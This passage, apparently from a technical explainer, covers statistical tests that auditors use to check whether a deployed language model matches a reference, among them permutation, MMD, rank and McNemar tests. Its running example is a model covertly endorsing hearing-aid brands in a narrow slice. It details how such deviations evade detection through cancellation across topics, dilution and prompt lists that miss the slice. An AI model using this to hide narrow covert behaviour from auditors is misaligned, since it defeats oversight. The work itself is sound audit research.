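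The two tests also have different null hypotheses. For a permutation test, the null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, whatever it is. For a Monte Carlo test, it is that the deployed model's responses come from the particular distribution the auditor simulates. If the auditor runs the reference with the wrong settings, the simulated values are wrong and the test no longer controls the false-alarm rate.

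### When shuffling is not allowed

A permutation test requires the pooled responses to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Any response could then just as well have appeared under the other label. Responses drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, but real audits can violate this condition in several ways.

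One mistake is to treat several responses to the same prompt as if each came from a separate prompt. Suppose two identical models each receive their own 20 random prompts and answer each prompt ten times. One prompt in ten always leads to a flag, because it invites brand names, and the others never do. Each model's sample contains 200 responses but only 20 independent pieces of information. Shuffling the 400 responses individually at the 5% level gives a false alarm in roughly 30% of such audits. If both models answer the same 20 prompts, individual shuffling instead exaggerates how much identical models would differ, so the test loses power.

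The samples can also differ because they were collected at different times. Gao and colleagues tried to query each commercial endpoint within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests spread some of the collection over several days, and in one case from 4 July to 8 August 2024. If all the reference responses were collected in July and all the deployed ones in August, an update in between will show up as a difference between the models. The date can also matter because the standard prompt format for Llama 3.1 inserts it into the model's hidden instructions. The researchers compared the length of their formatted prompts with the lengths that the providers reported, concluded that the providers were using an older format without the date, and switched to that format.

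Decoding settings have a large effect on a model's responses. One of them, temperature, controls how strongly the model favours its most probable next words. When Gao and colleagues compared a model at temperature 1 with the same model at 0.5 or 1.5, their test rejected equality in 97% to 100% of trials. A different system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, can change the responses just as much.

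In these last two cases the permutation test may be working correctly, since the two samples have different distributions, but the auditor would be wrong to attribute the difference to the model. No way of shuffling can separate the model's effect from that of the date or temperature if every deployed response has one date or temperature and every reference response has another. The auditor has to prevent the problem by using the same settings for both models and sending them prompts in random order over the same period. If collection takes several days, the auditor can also shuffle labels only among responses from the same day.

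### Shuffling within prompts, by prompt or by sign

Auditors can account for repeated prompts by restricting the shuffling. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a statistical paper used in brain imaging, distinguishes between shuffling observations only within blocks and shuffling whole blocks while keeping their contents in order. In a test of a language model, a block can be a prompt together with all the responses to it. The two methods test different null hypotheses, and which one is right depends on how the auditor collected the data.

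| How the auditor collected the data | What to shuffle | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random prompts for each model, one response each | Labels of single responses | Prompt-and-response pairs have the same distribution for both models |
| Same prompts for both models | Labels within each prompt | On every tested prompt, both models have the same distribution of responses |
| Separate random prompts for each model, several responses each | Labels of whole prompts | The set of responses to a random prompt has the same distribution for both models |
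| Same random prompts for both models, one score difference per prompt | Plus or minus sign of each difference | A difference of any given size is equally likely to favour either model |

Shuffling whole prompts would fix the audit that has 20 prompts per model, because the test would then compare 20 prompts from one model with 20 from the other. In tests on long conversations, the unit shuffled should be the whole conversation, because each reply depends on the earlier ones. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that this kind of shuffling controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on one another, but that it unavoidably reduces power because fewer rearrangements are available.

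In the earlier example with eight responses, suppose each model had answered the same four prompts once. The auditor can then swap or keep the two labels within each prompt, which gives 16 arrangements instead of 70. The smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, so even four violations by one model and none by the other would not be significant at the 5% level. A fifth prompt with the same result would lower p to 1/32.

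For paired data, swapping the two labels on a prompt reverses the sign of the difference between the responses, so the auditor can flip signs instead. If the grader flags both responses or neither, the difference is zero and a flip changes nothing, so only prompts on which the models disagree affect the p-value. If the grader flags only the deployed model on 12 prompts and only the reference on three, the p-value is the chance of at least 12 heads in 15 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.018.

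When the prompts are a random sample, the sign-flip test's null hypothesis for flags is true whenever the two models have the same overall flag rate. It can therefore be true even when the models' response distributions differ on individual topics. For example, the deployed model might break the rule more often than the reference for hearing aids and less often for mattresses, with the two differences cancelling out.

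### The smallest possible p-value

A test with B shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1/(B + 1). With 999 shuffles, the limit is 0.001, which is low enough for a single test at the 5% level but far too high for tests on many slices. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to limit false alarms across many tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 slices and an overall level of 5%, the cut-off for each slice is 0.00005. Meeting it takes at least 19,999 shuffles, and with exactly that many, a slice meets it only if no shuffle reaches the slice's observed value. With 199,999 shuffles, up to nine could reach it.

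For flag counts, 20,000 shuffles per slice take little computing time, but they can be impractical for kernel statistics, which compare the text of many pairs of responses. One such statistic was so slow that Gao and colleagues cut the number of simulations from 1,000 to 100, which is enough to test at the 5% level but not at any level below about 1%. Recording the largest statistic over all slices in each shuffle avoids the Bonferroni division of the significance level by the number of slices. A later section covers this method.

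Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, faced the same limit when testing whether a model had seen a benchmark, a published set of test questions, during training. A model that has memorised the published file should assign a higher probability to the file's question order than to shuffled orders. With 100 shuffles, the p-value could not fall below about 0.01. To reach the p-value of two in 100 billion that they obtained by another method, they would have needed about 100 billion shuffles, each with its own run of the model. The other method divides the benchmark into parts, compares the published order with the average shuffled order in each part, and applies a t-test to the differences. It has no such lower limit, but it controls false alarms only approximately in finite samples.

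Another shortcut is to fit a curve to the largest shuffled values and read smaller p-values from it. *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex*, a study of blind and sighted people's brains, used this method for p-values below 0.01 after 5,000 sign flips. These p-values are only as accurate as the curve's fit in its extreme tail, where there are few values to check it against.

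More shuffles do not help when the sample is too small. Four responses from each model cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/70. To reach 0.00005, the auditor needs at least nine responses from each model in the slice, because eight would allow only 12,870 labellings. With nine, the p-value is that low only if all the deployed model's responses are violations and none of the reference model's are. Testing 1,000 slices therefore takes at least 18,000 responses. If both models answer the same prompts once each, the minimum is 15 prompts per slice.

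### A permutation test for changed prompts

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents distribution-based perturbation analysis, which uses a permutation test to find out whether a change to a prompt alters a model's responses. The auditor collects k responses to the original prompt and k to the changed one, and converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then calculates one set of similarity scores for pairs of responses to the original prompt, and another for pairs with one response to each prompt. The test statistic measures how much the two sets of scores differ. For this, the main experiments use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

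To get a p-value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the 2k responses between the two prompts, rebuilds both sets of scores after each shuffle, and then applies the formula with the added one. Shuffling the similarity scores themselves would be wrong because they are not exchangeable. With 20 responses to each prompt there are 590 scores, and every response contributes to many of them. Reusing the same responses also saves money, since new calls to the model are usually the largest expense.

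In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then asked it again with an instruction to play one of eight roles. The researchers expected medical roles such as doctor or nurse to change the responses little, and roles such as comedian or child to change them more. GPT-4 roughly fitted this pattern, as its responses changed significantly for none of the four medical roles and two of the other four. Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, showed the reverse, with significant changes for three medical roles and none of the others. Overall, 18 of the 72 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, compared with about four expected by chance alone. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust, but two of the small models showed no significant change for any role. Those two may be stable, or their responses may vary so much that the test had little power.

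The procedure can also serve as a conformity test by comparing two models' responses to a fixed prompt. Two models' responses differed significantly from those of GPT-4, the reference model. Exchangeability is easier to defend here than in a mixed sample because all the responses answer the same prompt, but the null hypothesis covers only that prompt.

With enough samples, even a trivial difference can produce a small p-value. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) used permutation tests to compare text from language models with human writing. Each set had a million samples, so almost every difference was expected to be significant. Because a small p-value does not mean a large difference, Rauba and colleagues report the size of the statistic next to the p-value.

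The choice of statistic had a large effect on their results. With the default embedding model and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, none of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-3.5's responses. In further experiments on the same eight roles, all four medical roles had a significant effect when the researchers used any of three other embedding models. All four were also significant when the researchers compared the sets of scores using the energy distance, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

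## How does the test statistic decide which deviations are found?

Shuffling the labels controls false alarms for any statistic. Suppose an auditor compares the average number of commas per response. A permutation test on commas rejects at most 5% of the time if the deployed model behaves like the reference. The same limit holds if the deployed model covertly promotes a hearing aid but uses commas exactly as before, however many responses the auditor collects. The statistic reduces the collected text to one number, and the test has power only against deviations that change the typical value of that number.

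### Deviations that cancel out

For a behavioural rule, the obvious statistic is the difference in flag rates:

D = (flags from the deployed model − flags from the reference) / n,

where n is the number of responses from each model. D is an average over all prompts, so an increase on one topic can offset a decrease on another.

Suppose half the prompts concern travel and half concern kitchen equipment, and the grader flags 10% of the reference's responses on both topics. An update has made the deployed model promote an airline, but it has also made the model name fewer brands of saucepan. With 1,000 responses from each model, the expected counts are:

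| Invented example | Responses per model | Flags, reference | Flags, deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 500 | 50 | 90 |
| Kitchen equipment | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The expected value of D is zero, so a test based on D would rarely reject, even though a person asking about travel is almost twice as likely as before to receive a flagged response.

A chi-squared statistic prevents this cancellation. For each topic, the auditor divides the difference in flag rates by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares. For the counts in the table, travel contributes 13.3 and kitchen equipment 28.4. The total of 41.7 is far above 6.0, the cut-off for two topics at the 5% level.

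But squaring also makes chance differences positive, so they add up instead of cancelling. The more topics there are, the larger a real deviation must be to stand out from the chance differences. Suppose the flag rate rises from 10% to 12% on every topic, so there is no cancellation for squaring to prevent. To detect this rise with 80% power, a two-sided test of D needs about 3,800 responses from each model. A chi-squared test needs about 8,000 if it divides the prompts into ten equal topics, and about 20,000 if it divides them into a hundred.

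### Comparing whole responses

Statistics based on flags cannot detect a change that the grader ignores. An equality test can compare the texts themselves, for instance by counting how often each distinct pair of prompt and response occurs. If n_P(z) and n_Q(z) are the counts of pair z in the reference and deployed samples, each of size N, two statistics that Gao and colleagues tried are

L1 = Σ |n_P(z) − n_Q(z)| / N

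χ² = N² Σ [(n_P(z) − n_Q(z))² − n_P(z) − n_Q(z)] / [n_P(z) + n_Q(z)].

The L1 and χ² tests work when responses are short enough to recur, as one-word answers do. If every response is unique, each count is 0 or 1. L1 then equals 2 and χ² equals 0 whether the models are identical or completely different, so neither test can reject the null hypothesis.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by giving partial credit for similarity. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two responses are. In the version that Gao and colleagues use,

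MMD = E[k(two reference responses)] + E[k(two deployed responses)] − 2E[k(one of each)],

where E stands for the average over random pairs. If the models behave identically, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. It is positive if responses from the same model tend to be more alike than responses from different models.

The kernel determines which differences count. If k is 1 when the grader flags both responses and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the square of the difference in flag rates. Gao and colleagues compared three kernels that work on the text. The exact-match kernel gives 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token (a word or part of a word). The all-substrings kernel counts the runs of consecutive tokens that the responses share. The table shows their scores for "ask your audiologist first" paired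 with each of three other responses, treating each word as one token and ignoring the padding of short responses.

| Compared with "ask your audiologist first" | Exact match | Hamming | All substrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask your audiologist first | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| see your audiologist first | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| please ask your audiologist first | 0 | 0 | 10 |

One extra word at the start moves every later word out of position, which reduces the Hamming score to zero. The Hamming kernel also ignores how words combine. Suppose the reference model answers "Avoid Acme" half the time and "Choose Zenith" the other half, while the deployed model answers "Choose Acme" or "Avoid Zenith" equally often. The deployed model gives the opposite advice, but each word is as common in each position as it is in the reference model's answers, so the Hamming MMD is zero.

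The exact-match and all-substrings kernels don't have this gap. Both are universal, meaning their MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data they would reveal any difference. But the exact-match kernel needs repeated responses, as L1 and χ² do, and the all-substrings kernel is slow to compute.

Gao and colleagues set the similarity between responses to different prompts to zero, which makes the MMD a sum of distances, one for each prompt. None of these distances can be negative, so opposite changes on different prompts cannot cancel the way they did for travel and kitchen equipment. But the auditor needs several responses to each prompt, so the same budget covers fewer prompts.

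### The limits of general-purpose tests

An omnibus test is meant to detect any kind of deviation. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that such a test can have good power against only a limited number of unrelated deviations. He treats each deviation as an arrow. Its direction is the pattern of the deviation, and its length measures how easily a test designed for that exact pattern would detect it. Two arrows are at right angles if, roughly, evidence for one deviation is no evidence for the other.

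Take any test with significance level α and any set of directions at right angles to one another. In each direction, find the largest gap between the test's power and α among deviations of length K or less. Janssen's result is that

sum of the squared gaps ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of directions, so the total has the same upper limit however many there are. If α is 5% and K is 2.49, the length at which a specialised one-sided test has 80% power, that limit is about 23. An omnibus test can then reach 80% power in at most 40 directions. With 1,000 directions, its power is at most 20% in at least one of them, and with 10,000, at most 10%. Practical tests do worse. For example, a chi-squared test over 40 equal topics has a power of only about 17% against a deviation of length K on one topic.

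More data does not remove the limit. Janssen shows that the same bound holds at every sample size for deviations that shrink in proportion to 1/√n. A test with a universal kernel will eventually detect any fixed deviation as the sample grows, but at every sample size there are smaller ones it will probably miss. Janssen (2003), *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, calculates how spreading power evenly over d directions reduces a test's sensitivity. The smallest deviation that the test can reliably detect grows with the fourth root of d. The required sample size depends on the square of the deviation's size, so it grows roughly with the square root of d.

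The theorems cover tests that compare numbers with a known distribution. The large-sample theory for comparing two samples of numbers leads to the same mathematical model, but the theorems do not cover text from two language models. The problem is unlikely to be milder for text, because text can differ in so many ways. Janssen advises finding out which deviations a test is most sensitive to before using it. For example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In principle it can detect any difference, but it is mainly sensitive to shifts in the median. An auditor worried about covert endorsements should choose a statistic that responds to endorsements, such as the number of brand names, even though this reduces the test's power against other faults.

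### Experiments with the Hamming kernel

Gao and colleagues measured the power of these statistics by having models continue 25 random Wikipedia passages, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. The reference was a model at full numerical precision. The deployed model was either a quantised copy, whose weights are stored in fewer bits, or a watermarked one, whose word choices are slightly biased so that its text can be recognised later. The experiment covered five models and ten sets of 25 passages.

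With 250 responses from each side, or about ten per passage, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. It usually did better than the universal kernels, L1 and χ². In one comparison on the Wikipedia passages, the exact-match kernel detected 4-bit quantisation 5% of the time, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel. On programming tasks, where answers are more constrained, the exact-match kernel reached 77%.

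The median does not show how much the results differed between models. The Hamming test detected 8-bit quantisation in 79% of trials for Llama-3 8B but only 8% for the closely related Llama-3.1 8B. It was also weak against 16-bit precision (fp16), the mildest change. Its power there rose slowly as the sample grew, while other tests eventually reached 100%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fp16 version differs from the original in ways that the Hamming kernel hardly captures. The best statistic overall was therefore a poor choice for detecting this deviation, as one would expect from Janssen's result.

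They also fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code, then tested both versions on Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the examples, the test detected either kind of fine-tuning more than half the time, so even training on code had measurably changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles. The test's power rose sooner when the training text resembled the test passages.

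An auditor might therefore detect a change in a narrow slice through its side effects on other prompts, without sending any prompts from the slice. But the experiment used only one model, and the training adjusted all its weights. A hidden rule that intercepts only questions about hearing aids would have no side effects on other prompts. Harmless fine-tuning also has side effects, so after a rejection the auditor would still have to find out what the model had learned.

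### What the commercial audit found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the Hamming test to 31 endpoints from nine companies that served four Llama models. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if its responses differed significantly from the model's responses at both precisions. They ran each test at the 1% level on ten samples and counted a difference only if at least half of those tests found one. They also tested the smaller models on programming tasks and general instructions, and corrected for using three sets of prompts. Each set cost less than a dollar per endpoint.

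The 11 endpoints that failed were all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication.

Some failures involved large differences. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's version solved none of the programming tasks, while the original solved 17%. Amazon's version also failed the test but solved 19%. Both count as failures, but the size of the MMD can help an auditor decide which endpoints to examine first.

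The passes are harder to interpret because an endpoint serving an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B or Llama-3.1 8B would very likely have passed. Under this audit's strict rules, the test rejected the 8-bit Llama-3 8B in none of the trials and the 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B in 12%.

### Ranking each response among reference responses

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistic that needs only one response per prompt from the deployed model, but the auditor must be able to run the reference model and read its probabilities.

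1. Send each prompt once to the deployed model and 100 times to the reference.
2. Score every response by its log-rank. For each token, list all possible tokens in order of the reference's probabilities, find the token's place in the list, and take the logarithm. The score is the average over the response.
3. Calculate the share of reference responses with a lower score than the deployed one. If some scores tie, add a random fraction of the tied share.
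4. Test whether the resulting ranks, one per prompt, are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the deployed response scores higher than 30 of the 100 reference responses and ties with another 10, its rank is a random number between 0.30 and 0.40. When the two models are identical, the deployed response is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference responses, so the ranks are uniform over many prompts. This holds however much the prompts differ, because each deployed response is ranked only against reference responses to the same prompt.

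For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n prompts and the ranks sorted from r₁ to r_n, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]².

Each term compares a rank with the value it would have if the ranks were perfectly evenly spaced.

The researchers gave each test 100 queries to the deployed model. The rank test used 100 real user prompts once each, while the Hamming test used 10 prompts ten times each. They let a substitute answer a varying share of the queries and averaged each test's power over all shares from zero to one. For 4-bit quantisation, the rank test's average power was 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59 on three models, compared with 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 for the Hamming test. For hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules, average power was 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the Hamming test.

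The paper's results include exceptions to its claim that the rank test is better in all settings. The Hamming test did slightly better on an 8-bit version of Llama (0.16 against 0.13), and neither test was reliable for the 8-bit versions of the other two models. The rank test also had more data, with 100 reference responses for every query. The extra data alone does not explain its results, because a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores, without ranking them within prompts, did much worse at detecting quantisation (0.02, 0.47 and 0.33 for the 4-bit versions).

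A test's result can depend heavily on trivial features of the text. The Hamming test rejected a version of Mistral hosted commercially by Hugging Face in 100% of trials, while the rank test rejected it in 19%. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the service left out the space at the start of each response, which moved every character by one place, much as "please" did in the table of kernels. When they restored the space, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

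The rank test can miss changes that cancel out across prompts, because it pools the ranks from all prompts before checking that they are uniform. Suppose the deployed model's ranks always fall in the upper half on travel prompts and in the lower half on kitchen prompts, spread evenly within each half. If the two topics are equally common, the pooled ranks are uniform and the test has no power, even though the model's behaviour has changed on every prompt. An auditor could detect the change by testing each topic separately.

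### Letting the data choose the statistic

The auditor can train a program, called a classifier, to tell the two models' responses apart, instead of choosing a statistic in advance. The auditor trains it on part of the data and uses its accuracy on the rest as the statistic. If the models are identical, the classifier does no better than chance on average. With 200 unseen responses, half from each model, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the models are identical if the classifier labels at least 113 correctly.

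A classifier can pick up differences nobody thought to look for, such as a favourite phrase or an unusual way of ending a reply. But training uses up responses that could otherwise have served as evidence, and the classifier will learn frequent differences first. If the deployed model starts more of its replies with "Certainly", the result may be highly significant because of that word alone, without helping to find endorsements. Zhu and colleagues did not include a trained classifier in their experiments. They thought an existing one required too many queries and cited a report that it failed to detect quantisation.

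Janssen's limit applies to adaptive tests too. In Janssen's follow-up work, he notes that no adaptive goodness-of-fit test is superior overall.

### When honest providers differ

The null hypothesis in *API-TAIL* covers a set of honest configurations. To set the cut-off for rejection, *API-TAIL* simulates 16 to 19 of them, with different temperatures, default instructions and repetition penalties. For each configuration, it finds the value that the test statistic exceeds only 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these values as the cut-off.

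With cut-offs set this way, adapted versions of the Hamming and rank tests had no measurable power when a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests. A further check with ten responses per prompt, closer to how Gao and colleagues used the Hamming test, also found no power, even when the substitute answered 25% of requests. Temperature and penalties affect every response, so a legitimate configuration can shift a general statistic more than a substitute that answers 10% of requests.

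*API-TAIL* proposes a test that looks for individual outliers. It measures how improbable each response is under the advertised model, subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the assumed temperature until these scores average about zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. Finally, it counts the responses that still score above 3. In the two comparisons where the other tests had no power, this count had a power of 0.33 and 0.89.

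The company that developed the method also adapted the competing tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The outlier count can also fail. In one setting with longer responses, it detected 10% substitution by an older Qwen model 69% of the time when one provider served that model, but never when the developer's own platform served it. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help. The statistic may also be poorly suited to the hearing-aid example, because a fluent recommendation need not contain any words that are improbable under the reference.

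### Counting only the prompts where models disagree

If both models answer the same prompts and a grader marks each answer, the auditor can compare the marks prompt by prompt. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, developed at Amazon to check whether making a model cheaper to run has reduced its accuracy. It is a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test.

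Let b be the number of questions that only the original model answers correctly and c the number that only the cheaper model answers correctly. The estimated drop in accuracy is (b − c)/N, where N is the number of questions. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect b − c, so, as in the sign-flip test on flags, the p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's original statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), does not depend on the direction of the change.

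Treating the two accuracy figures as independent would discard much of the information gained by giving both models the same questions. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points over 25,282 questions. The standard error of the difference was 0.19 points with the paired method, but would have been 0.44 if each model had answered its own set of questions. On about 2,280 questions, only one of the two models was right, the original on roughly 1,240 and the compressed version on roughly 1,040. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002.

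Another compressed version disagreed with the original on almost as many questions, about 2,200, but its gains and losses were nearly equal, and the test did not flag it. Rounding errors altered the mark on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions even after changes that should not affect a model's answers, such as running it on different hardware. Kübler and colleagues therefore argue against treating the number of changed answers as evidence of damage.

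If δ is the true drop in accuracy and f the share of questions on which the models disagree, the approximate power at the 5% level is

1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/f)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Disagreements in both directions raise f without raising δ, so they make the same drop harder to detect. With about 20,000 questions and disagreement on 4.2% of them, the test would detect a drop of 0.3 points roughly two-thirds of the time.

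The paper says its tests can confidently attribute an observed drop of 0.3 points to real degradation. Its supporting example is a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for which three ways of combining the benchmarks gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The researchers flag a model if any of the three is below 0.05, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for three tests, none of these p-values would be significant.

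The three ways of combining benchmarks are again best at detecting different deviations. Pooling all the disagreements works best when accuracy drops a little on every benchmark. Taking the largest standardised drop on any one benchmark works best when accuracy drops on only one. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, performs between these two in Kübler and colleagues' simulations.

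The test can serve as a conformity test if an unflagged response counts as correct. In the travel and kitchen example, suppose that both models answer the same prompts and disagree as rarely as the totals allow. The deployed model then has 40 extra flags on travel, and the reference has 40 extra on kitchen equipment. The p-value is 0.54 for the pooled data. It is less than one in a trillion for travel alone, where the deployed model is the one flagged in all 40 disagreements.

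Questions on which the two models agree carry no information about the difference between them, so the researchers recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to produce disagreements. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which it got the same mark every time. Removing these would have cut the number of questions almost in half while keeping 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements between the original model and a heavily compressed version.

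This shortcut is risky in a search for violations. The other 356 disagreements were on questions where the original model had seemed completely stable. If the reference almost never breaks the rule, a new fault would appear on questions like these. A reference with a 1% flag rate has a 90% chance of producing no flags in ten responses to a hearing-aid prompt. An auditor who used the shortcut would then discard the prompt, even though the deployed model breaks the rule on it every time.

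## Can a test of aggregate behaviour detect a deviation in a narrow slice?

An aggregate test, which pools all the sampled inputs into one statistic, can detect a deviation in a narrow slice if the sample is large enough. The required sample size depends mainly on the slice's share of inputs, s, and on how often the grader flags conforming responses. It grows in proportion to 1/s if the grader never flags them, and to 1/s² if it sometimes does.

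### The dilution formula

If the flag rate in a slice rises from p₀ to p₁ and stays at p₀ everywhere else, the overall flag rate rises by s(p₁ − p₀), or 0.069 percentage points in the running example. The test has to distinguish this rise from a chance difference between two samples.

For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.486 times its standard error. The test rejects above 1.645 standard errors, and the remaining 0.841 ensures that four samples in five fall above that cut-off. If each model answers its own n random prompts once, this requires

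n = 2.486² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p(1 − p)] / [s(p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p is the deployed model's overall flag rate. For the hearing-aid slice, n is about 266,000 prompts for each model. An auditor who already knows the reference's flag rate needs no reference sample, and about 132,000 prompts to the deployed model are enough.

Only about 266 of the 266,000 prompts concern hearing aids, and these produce about 184 more flags than they should. The other prompts produce roughly 2,660 mistaken flags for each model, and the difference between the two models' totals typically varies by about 74 flags by chance.

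An auditor who already suspected a deviation on hearing aids would need only two prompts about them. If the auditor rejects when the grader flags either response, the power is 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and the false-alarm rate is about 2%.

The table shows how the sample size changes with the slice share when the flag rate in the slice is fixed at 70%. The last column covers a case discussed later, in which conforming responses never raise a flag.

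| Slice share | Prompts per model for 80% power, grader flags 1% of conforming responses | Prompts for a 95% chance of one flag, grader flags no conforming responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 107 | 42 |
| 1% | 3,440 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 266,000 | 4,280 |
| 0.01% | 25.8 million | 42,800 |

In the middle column, once slices are narrow enough, making a slice ten times narrower requires a sample a hundred times larger. Narrowing it from 10% of prompts to 1% requires a sample only 32 times larger, because a slice that holds 10% of prompts itself produces so many flags that the mistaken ones have little effect on the required sample size.

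A sample of 266,000 requests is not always expensive. In *API-TAIL*'s experiments, 200 requests to mid-sized open models cost at most $0.155. At that price, 266,000 requests would cost about $200, and the 25.8 million needed for the narrowest slice would cost about $20,000. Larger models and longer conversations would cost more, and the auditor also has to pay for grading.

A bigger problem is that a rejection doesn't identify its cause. If innocent brand mentions raised the grader's rate of mistaken flags from 1% to 1.07%, the test would reject about as often as it does for the hidden endorsements. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to keep the prompts and look for topics where the flags concentrate.

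### When conforming behaviour never raises a flag

If p₀ is zero, a single flag is enough to reject, and the auditor only has to reach the slice. Each random prompt has a probability of sp₁ of producing a flag, so the chance of at least one flag in n prompts is 1 − (1 − sp₁)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n ≈ ln(20) / (sp₁),

or about 4,280 prompts in the running example. Halving the slice share now doubles the sample instead of quadrupling it, because there are no mistaken flags to hide the real ones.

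People can remove the example grader's mistakes by checking every response it flags. With 4,280 random prompts, it would flag about 46 responses, three of them real violations and 43 mistakes. Reading 46 responses is much less work than collecting another 260,000, but the readers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed one mistaken flag in a hundred, they would report a violation in 35% of audits of a conforming model. When they are unsure about a flag, they can send the same prompt to the model several more times.

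If the grader flagged 0.1% of conforming responses instead of 1%, the aggregate test would need about 34,100 prompts per model, a little over an eighth of the number needed at 1%.

An auditor should not assume that p₀ is zero because the grader has raised no false alarms so far. Over 4,280 prompts, the false-alarm rate of the whole test stays below 5% only if the grader wrongly flags fewer than about 12 responses in a million. To establish this with 95% confidence by sampling, the auditor would need about 256,000 conforming responses with no flags, nearly as many as the 266,000 that the simpler test was supposed to save.

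Sending both models the same prompts can also reduce the background. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a score into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers. The variance of the difference between two models' scores divides in the same way. If some questions are hard for both models, using the same prompts removes that shared difficulty from the comparison, but not the randomness of each model's answers.

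In the running example, every prompt outside the slice has the same 1% chance of a mistaken flag, and the flags for the two models are independent. Pairing therefore does not help, and the auditor still needs about 266,000 prompts. Suppose instead that the grader always makes its mistakes on the same 1% of prompts, whichever model answers them. The mistaken flags then cancel, and the two models' marks differ only on hearing-aid prompts. Five such disagreements, all with the deployed model flagged, give a p-value of 1/32. With about 9,700 prompts, the auditor has an 80% chance of finding at least five, and the required number of prompts grows as 1/s. Real graders probably fall between these two cases, so an auditor should measure how often the grader's mistakes recur before choosing a sample size.

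### What dilution does to MMD

Dilution also affects maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), but how much depends on whether the kernel uses the prompt. Gao and colleagues define MMD as the squared distance between the average features of two samples, where the features are the aspects of the text that the kernel compares.

If the kernel ignores which prompt produced each response, all the responses go into one average. A deviation in the slice moves that average by only s times as much as it moves the slice's own average. Squaring the distance gives

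MMD = s² × MMD within the slice.

For the hearing-aid slice, this reduces the distance by a factor of one million. The sampling error of a pooled MMD shrinks roughly as 1/n, so the required sample again grows as 1/s².

The kernel that Gao and colleagues use averages a separate distance for each prompt, so the loss is smaller:

MMD = s × average MMD for prompts in the slice.

This formula holds for a list of equally likely prompts, where s is the slice's share of the list. The distance falls by a factor of one thousand instead of one million because each distance is squared before the averaging.

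The sampling error of a per-prompt test behaves differently, so this smaller loss does not make the test a thousand times more efficient. With k responses from each model to each of m prompts, the error is roughly proportional to 1/(k√m). For a fixed total of mk responses, the test is therefore more sensitive when the auditor uses fewer prompts and collects more responses to each, as long as the list still contains prompts from the slice. With only one response from each model per prompt, the auditor has no pairs of responses from the same model to compare using this kernel, and so cannot calculate the statistic.

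### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts in each of their Wikipedia experiments. A random list of that size has a 2.5% chance of including any prompts from a slice that holds 0.1% of inputs. Sending each prompt more times doesn't change this chance. If the list misses the slice, every later audit that uses the same list will miss it too. A test that misses the slice can detect the deviation only if it also affects responses to other prompts, as fine-tuning did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

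| Different random prompts | Chance of including a prompt from a 0.1% slice |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 250 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

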